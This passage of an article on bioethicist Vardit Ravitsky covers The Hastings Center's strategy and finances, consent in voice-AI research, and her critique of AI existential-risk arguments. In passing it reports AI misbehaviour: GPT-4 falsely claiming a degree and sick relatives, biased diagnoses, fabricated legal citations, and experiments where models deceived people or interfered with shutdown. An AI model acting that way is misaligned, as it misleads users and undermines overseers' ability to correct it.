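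This can be reconciled with her defence of women's choices about prenatal testing against the aims of public health, because she objected to those aims partly on behalf of disabled people, as a matter of justice. Reconciling the two is harder when solidarity means overriding someone's choice, as in a lockdown. In her essay, she raises the question of how to weigh liberty against the public interest in keeping people at home but does not answer it.

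By July 2021 Ravitsky also taught part-time at Harvard Medical School, where she was a senior lecturer on global health and social medicine, and she kept that post when she left Montreal for The Hastings Center. Harvard Medical School's *Vardit Ravitsky, PhD* also lists her as a member of the school's Center for Bioethics.

### Taking over The Hastings Center

The philosopher Daniel Callahan and the psychoanalyst Willard Gaylin founded The Hastings Center in 1969. It is a nonprofit research institute in Garrison, north of New York City, and is independent of any university or political party. It publishes two journals and describes itself as the oldest independent institute of its kind. It cannot make rules, but courts and hospitals have used its work. In 1990, for example, the US Supreme Court cited its guidelines on end-of-life care in the case of Nancy Cruzan, whose parents wanted to stop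 her tube feeding.

Ravitsky had admired the Center since her doctoral years in Israel, when she read its journal, the Hastings Center Report, from cover to cover. By the time it hired her, she was a fellow of both the Center and the Canadian Academy of Health Sciences.

Her predecessor, Mildred Solomon, had announced in 2022 that she would leave the following June after 11 years. Joseph Fins of Weill Cornell Medicine and Christine Grady, head of the NIH bioethics department where Ravitsky had once been a fellow, led the search for a successor with help from a recruitment firm. The board announced Ravitsky's appointment on 29 March 2023, and she took office on 1 September. Bradford Gray, the board's chairman, praised her as "a brilliant ethicist who understands the world beyond academia".

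In an interview with The Hastings Center on her arrival, she said that she would first continue Solomon's work and then consult the whole field about a five-year plan. She wanted bioethics to keep protecting patients and research subjects but also address climate change, migration and threats to democracy, which she saw as a return to Van Rensselaer Potter's original, broader idea of bioethics. She also wanted the Center to speak more to the public. Misinformation had caused deaths during the pandemic, she said, and facts alone do not persuade people who reject the scientific method, so bioethicists have to engage with their values. In The Hastings Center's *Forward and Outward…Together*, she names the common good, human flourishing, global solidarity and practical impact as priorities.

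### The plan, the name and the money

The consultation led to a strategic plan for 2025 to 2029. The board approved it in December 2024, according to The Hastings Center's *2024 annual report* (2025). Ravitsky presented it in New York on 24 April 2025, in a discussion with Joshua Boger, who founded the drug company Vertex, and the New York Times reporter Gina Kolata. Hundreds of people attended in person or online, according to The Hastings Center's *Hastings Center Unveils Strategic Plan*.

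In her essay *Bioethics and Optimism at Work*, Ravitsky gives the plan's priorities as promoting justice, overcoming "collective-level barriers" and building trust in science and health care, which are close to the aims she stated when she arrived. The Hastings Center's account of its first year under the plan, *2025 Highlights*, features biotechnologies, AI in health and trust in science, and the wider environment is less prominent. On her global aims, the Center's *Our Scholars Spoke at Public and Academic Events Around the World* lists her talks in Hong Kong and Beijing in February 2025 and a workshop on genetics and disability in Guangzhou. Such talks are a start on those aims, but they are easier to arrange than research on what countries owe one another.

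The Center adopted a new name along with the plan, The Hastings Center for Bioethics. In its *Strategic Plan*, the Center explains that the added words should clarify its mission for a broader audience, but also that it welcomes the ambiguity of "bioethics" because it keeps the scope of its work broad. Those two aims fit together awkwardly, but the broad scope suits Ravitsky, the Center's president, who thinks bioethics should cover climate as well as clinical care.

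The Center is small for an institute with such broad aims. ProPublica's *Hastings Center Inc*, which uses tax filings, lists 2024 revenue of $4.97 million and expenses of $4.56 million. The Center's net assets of $13.5 million would cover nearly three years of expenses at that level, if donors' conditions allowed it to spend everything. In 2025 revenue rose to about $5.7 million and expenses to about $5.1 million.

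Contributions made up 79% of The Hastings Center's revenue in 2024, while its *Support Us* puts the share from philanthropy at 45%. The figures may cover different years, but research grants probably account for much of the gap, because American tax forms also count them as contributions. The Center takes part in AI research funded by the NIH, a federal agency, so it could lose money if the government turned against its work.

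### Justice under political pressure

Ravitsky discussed that pressure in a 2025 podcast, PRIM&R's *AI, Trust, and the Future of Bioethics with Vardit Ravitsky, PhD*. She said the Center would put more effort into justice and equity, even though questions about access to care that once seemed ordinary now take courage to ask. After the change of administration in Washington, she and the heads of similar organizations agreed not to react to every announcement. In her view, an institute should not keep rewriting its mission or vocabulary to suit the moment, even when its funding is at risk. She also wants bioethicists to listen to people whose views they find foreign, without giving up their standards of evidence.

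An institute may not be able to work on equity and remain nonpartisan, since Americans now divide along party lines even over the word "equity." Ravitsky answers that the Center has always worked on these questions and is only continuing to do so. This is a good reason to keep asking who gets care, but it is less helpful once the Center recommends a remedy, because people who agree on the facts can still disagree about what fairness requires.

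Some bioethicists have similar doubts about the field as a whole. Julian Savulescu, who signed the reply to Magnus with Ravitsky, complained in his commentary on Qatar that much of bioethics had become "missionary". He meant that people now enter debates on structural injustice, human rights or climate change to bring about change, instead of questioning their own assumptions, as they should. The same complaint could be made about The Hastings Center's plan, which makes promoting justice a priority, though Savulescu was not writing about the Center. Ravitsky and her co-authors said they agreed with his analysis. Her call to listen more widely partly answers the complaint, but the test will be whether the Center publishes conclusions that its supporters dislike.

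By contrast, one reader of her pandemic essay complained that many leading bioethics institutions had ignored or cautiously played down global injustice, and asked why the change had taken so long.

The National Academy of Medicine, which advises on health and medical policy, elected Ravitsky in October 2026. She had already served on the steering committee for its AI code of conduct. Callahan and Gaylin had been members of the academy before her. Fins, who chaired the Center's board and had helped choose her, called the election a tribute to her leadership as well as her scholarship. The academy's stated reasons, as The Hastings Center reports them, do not include her leadership.

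## How did she come to work on AI, and what does she say about it?

Ravitsky's main work on AI began in September 2022, while she was still in Montreal, with an NIH programme called Bridge2AI. AI systems learn from large collections of examples, and medicine has few that are both large and representative of patients. Bridge2AI pays researchers to build such collections. It has four projects, each collecting a different kind of data. Ravitsky co-leads the ethics work on two of them with Jean-Christophe Bélisle-Pipon of Simon Fraser University, according to *FHS assistant professor to co-develop ethics standards for innovative new AI initiative* (Mah, 2022).

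She sees AI as a continuation of her earlier subjects. In her interview with PRIM&R, she says her whole career has been about identity. Egg donation and genetics made people ask what it means to be related to someone, and chatbots now make them ask what it means to be human.

### Voices and cells

One of the two projects, Cell Maps for Artificial Intelligence, addresses a weakness of AI in genetics. A model may predict people's traits from their genes without anyone understanding how the genes produce those traits. The project is building maps of the structures inside human cells to help explain the steps between genes and traits. According to the Hastings Center, the ethics team's task is to provide guidance on how to develop, share and use the maps responsibly.

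The other project looks for signs of disease in the voice. A growth on the vocal cords can make a voice hoarse, and depression can flatten it. Yael Bensoussan, a throat specialist at the University of South Florida, leads the project, which covers five categories of disease. The NIH awarded the university $3.8 million for it in 2022, and the grant was due to run through November 2026, according to AI Analytics.

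A program trained on the voices of only some kinds of speakers may make mistakes with others. Bensoussan's team therefore set quotas for race, ethnicity and accent and recruited through clinics in poorer areas, as The Harvard Crimson (2022) reported. Ravitsky told the newspaper that part of the mission should be to narrow health gaps between rich and poor countries, and within countries, instead of widening them again.

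Consent is a harder problem. Researchers usually remove names and addresses before sharing medical data, but this does little to anonymize a voice recording, because anyone with another sample of the voice may be able to match the two. Suppose a man with a hoarse voice records a few sentences at a clinic to help researchers detect throat cancer. The recording goes into a database that other teams can use, and years later one of them uses it to train a program to detect early Parkinson's disease, a purpose nobody had mentioned to him. He could withdraw his recording from the database, but he could not easily remove its influence from a program already trained on it.

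The researchers could share measurements of pitch and rhythm instead of the sound itself, but other teams could then do less with the data. They could require every team to promise not to identify anyone, and trust them to keep it. Or they could ask the man again before each new use, which is slow and fails if he has moved. Recruiting a wider range of people makes all this harder. Someone with an unusual accent or a rare disease is easier to recognize, so the recordings that do most to correct bias may be the hardest to make anonymous.

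A good consent process would explain these risks, but it would not protect people who never joined the study. Once a program can detect Parkinson's disease from speech, an insurer could run it on customers' calls, and only a law or regulation could prevent that.

One of the project's formal aims is to write new consent guidelines for voice data. Ravitsky also co-wrote a study of what clinicians, patients and experts in voice AI thought would make the technology trustworthy. It stresses transparency and informed consent, according to The Hastings Center's *What Would Make Voice AI in Health Care Ethical and Trustworthy?*. In another article, she and other members of the project looked at the websites of 25 start-ups working on voice and health. The companies promoted their innovations but said little about anything else, The Hastings Center reported.

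### A code of conduct and a story for Congress

In 2025 the National Academy of Medicine published an AI Code of Conduct for health care, which Ravitsky helped develop as a member of its steering committee. She told PRIM&R that its commitments include advancing humanity, ensuring equity, involving the people AI affects, improving the well-being of health workers, and monitoring how well the tools perform.

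Few people would object to these commitments, and many other bodies have issued similar lists. Ravitsky thinks this code is more useful because it explains what the commitments mean for particular groups. It has sections for AI developers, researchers, health systems and insurers, patients and their families, federal agencies, and experts in safety, ethics and equity. Monitoring, for example, might require a developer to test a tool on many kinds of patients, and a hospital to check that it still works on its own patients. But the academy only gives advice, so the code will have an effect only if hospitals and regulators choose to use it.

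Ravitsky is more optimistic about medical AI than her work on its risks might suggest. She expects early benefits from programs that write up doctors' notes and from tools that help with diagnosis. She thinks people should compare AI with the care a patient would otherwise get, not with perfect care, because the care patients receive now is full of human error.

This is a sensible standard, and it matters most where the alternative is a long wait or no doctor. It needs care, though, because a tool can make fewer mistakes than doctors on average and still do worse for some groups of patients. A fault in a widely used program can also affect more patients than one doctor's bad habit, because it can reach every hospital that has bought the program.

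The Hastings Center has tried to bring these questions to Congress through a project called Hastings on the Hill. Busy politicians rarely read bioethics papers, so the staff wrote what they call a patient journey, the story of a Mrs. Jones going through a health crisis. AI is involved at every stage of her care, whether or not she knows it. Readers are meant to consider whether they would want to be told, whether they would worry about their privacy, and whether they should be able to opt out. The story is a good way to show lawmakers what the choices are, although they can't learn from it how much a right to opt out would cost or how many patients would use it.

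### The falling sky

In 2023 the heads of several AI companies signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Ravitsky responded in the *Journal of Medical Ethics* with Jecker, Atuire, Bélisle-Pipon and the bioethicist Anita Ho. *AI and the falling sky* (Jecker et al., 2024) argued that existential risk (X-risk), the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential, makes such good headlines that it diverts attention from harms AI is already causing. All five helped to write the paper and Jecker took overall responsibility for it, so it is impossible to say which arguments are Ravitsky's own.

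They give examples of harm AI has already done. In one study, the language model GPT-4 gave different diagnoses and treatment advice depending on a patient's race or gender. When a patient asked how it knew so much about a diabetes drug, GPT-4 claimed to have a master's degree in public health and relatives with the disease. A US court fined a lawyer $5,000 for citing cases that ChatGPT had made up. They also worry about people who are missing from the data entirely. About 90% of people in Mozambique had no internet access, so a typical household there produced no digital data for AI to learn from.

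They distrust the people giving the warnings. AI companies make money from AI, so relying on them for ethical guidance creates a conflict of interest. That is a good reason to check the companies' claims, but it does not show which way they are biased. Talk of extinction may make a product sound powerful, but it may also bring strict regulation. The same worry applies to the academy's code, since Microsoft and Google had seats on the committee with Ravitsky, though patients' representatives and independent experts did too.

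The paper's main philosophical target is longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. Longtermism is closely tied to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its resources. The authors object that longtermists claim to speak for all humanity, though most of their leading voices come from a narrow group of Western academics and technology executives. They add that the theory relies on utilitarianism, which counts everyone's well-being equally, while many traditions start from what people owe to their family and community. They also argue that if AI wiped out humanity, the people who never came to exist would not have been wronged.

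Longtermists have answers to this. The paper quotes Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, who says that neglecting the future "privileges a tiny minority of humans" over all those yet to be born. William MacAskill, another leading longtermist, asks readers to imagine living every human life, past and future, and consider what they would want people to do today. Future people can't vote or object, so they have even less say than the groups the authors want to protect. A movement's narrow membership is a reason to look for blind spots, but it doesn't make the movement's conclusions false.

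The point about people who never exist is weaker still, because extinction would also kill everyone alive at the time. Even someone who cares only about people living today has a strong reason to prevent it. The authors also appeal to African philosophy, which they say may permit some partiality towards the living. This does not clearly help their case, because they also cite a philosopher who finds in it a sense of community that includes future generations.

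Other bioethicists responded in the same journal. *A Sleight of Hand* (2024) sided with the paper, arguing that longtermists let uncertain benefits to an unlimited number of future people outweigh definite harms to people now. Law, Syropoulos and Earp (2024), in *Artificial intelligence, existential risk and equity*, called for a "multigenerational bioethics" that would consider both present and future people. The title of the five authors' follow-up, *Stoking fears of AI X-Risk (while forgetting justice here and now)* (2024), suggests that they had not softened their position.

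They propose that people take X-risk from AI seriously but weigh it against present harms, other existential risks and the large benefits AI might bring, such as new antibiotics. They think it inconsistent to halt AI while doing little about nuclear weapons or climate change. The proposal is reasonable, but they overstate their case when they say that most discussions of AI X-risk leave out the other dangers, since the company leaders' statement they quote includes two of them.

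### Does the argument hold up?

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the claim about diversion in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three online experiments with 10,800 people in the US and Britain. Between February and June 2024, they showed some participants five news items about AI as a threat to humanity's survival. Other groups read about AI's present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing different outcomes. In later experiments, they also rated how likely those outcomes were and how much they would matter.

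Reading about existential threats made people rate AI as more capable of causing them, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. It did not consistently make them less concerned about present harms. In the first experiment, they also rated AI as slightly more capable of causing present harms. The second experiment gave some support to the claim that existential threats divert attention from present harms, because people who had read about those threats rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That result narrowly missed statistical significance after the researchers corrected for the number of tests, and it did not reappear in the third and largest experiment. People in that experiment thought present harms were more likely than existential ones, whatever they had read.

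This is good evidence that such news does not make the public forget about present harms, at least in the short term. It is weaker evidence about money and political time, because a legislature can hold only so many hearings even if people can worry about two things at once. In *Beyond the robot apocalypse*, a blog post about their paper, Jecker, Atuire and colleagues (2024) complained that fear of catastrophe leads investors to fund philosophers who study future threats. The experiments did not examine that claim.

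The post also says that catastrophe "sells too well". But Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) report in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public action, and that people become more concerned when they hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. They tested their messages on 1,063 people. Nature's 2023 survey of 1,600 scientists, which the five authors themselves cite in their paper, also counts against this claim. Existential risk was constantly in the news at the time, but most of the scientists' concerns were about nearer problems such as biased results and fraud.

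The paper also claims that forecasts of X-risk from AI "cannot draw on empirical evidence". It quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, but he made the narrower point that nobody can work out the yearly odds of an AI catastrophe from past cases, as one can with asteroid strikes. That is still true. But the argument for X-risk depends partly on how AI systems behave, which researchers can study. In experiments published by 2025, leading models sometimes deceived people or interfered with attempts to shut them down. Many of these situations were artificial, and none yields a probability of extinction, but the results are still empirical evidence, so the paper's claim is too strong.

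It also undermines the authors' comparisons. They think that other threats are at least as likely as AI to become existential, and that AI's great benefits are at least as likely as its existential risks. Without any evidence about the risk from AI, they would have no basis for either claim.

### Budva and Paris

Ravitsky has been willing to work with people who prioritize existential risk. On 30 and 31 May 2024, The Hastings Center held a conference on existential threats in Budva, Montenegro, with Oxford's Uehiro Centre and the Center for the Study of Bioethics in Belgrade. She gave a keynote called "Bioethics' Capacity to Address Existential Threats: A Path Forward".

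The falling sky paper is less constructive than the abstract for a joint talk by the same authors, which was also on the programme. In The Center for the Study of Bioethics' *Book of Abstracts* (2024), they count the destruction of marginalized societies as a second type of X-risk, alongside human extinction. They want to reduce both by securing for everyone a minimum level of basic capabilities, such as life, health and control over one's surroundings. This would require people to keep control of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and to oversee the AI that helps run water, energy and health systems. The wider definition brings justice into the debate on X-risk, but it also makes the term less precise, since the destruction of one society would be a terrible wrong that humanity could still survive and recover from.

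The conference issued an appeal urging governments to take existential risks more seriously. Ravitsky co-signed an introduction to its papers (Singer, Rakić and colleagues, 2025, in *Preventing Existential Risks and Other Disasters*). The introduction says it is hard to imagine a more important issue and cites Ord's rough estimate of a one in six chance that humanity will die out within a century. It also mentions his suggestion that the world spend 1% of its income on reducing the risk, and comments that "it would be hard to argue that it is too much."

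This does not fit easily with a paper that warned against giving X-risk disproportionate weight. The two texts can be partly reconciled, since the introduction covers pandemics, nuclear war and climate change as well as AI, and the paper called for considering all of them together. The passage on spending also cites Peter Singer's arguments, so it may reflect his views more than hers, although she put her name to both texts.

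Ord was a listed keynote speaker at the next conference, which The Hastings Center helped to organize in Paris on 11 and 12 June 2026. In his abstract, published by The Center for the Study of Bioethics, he argues that nobody can tell whether faster progress is good without knowing whether it also brings humanity's end closer. The falling sky paper warned that slowing AI could deprive people of its benefits. If Ord is right, those benefits cannot be weighed without first asking how speeding up AI would affect that risk.

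Ravitsky gave opening remarks and one of the closing keynotes, "What are Humans Good for in the Age of AI?", according to The Center for the Study of Bioethics' *Existential Threats and Other Disasters*. In the abstract, she and her co-authors ask whether there is any reason in principle to keep some roles in people's relationships for humans rather than chatbots. They argue that belonging to the human species is a poor reason. Having a body or being a person is a better one, but AI might one day overcome those limits too. They propose protecting "shared moral governance", which presumably means the way people in a relationship work out together what they owe each other and hold each other to it. A chatbot that reminds a patient to take a pill would not threaten that, but one that replaced a close friend might. However, if AI could one day become a person, it is hard to see why it could not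 share in moral governance.
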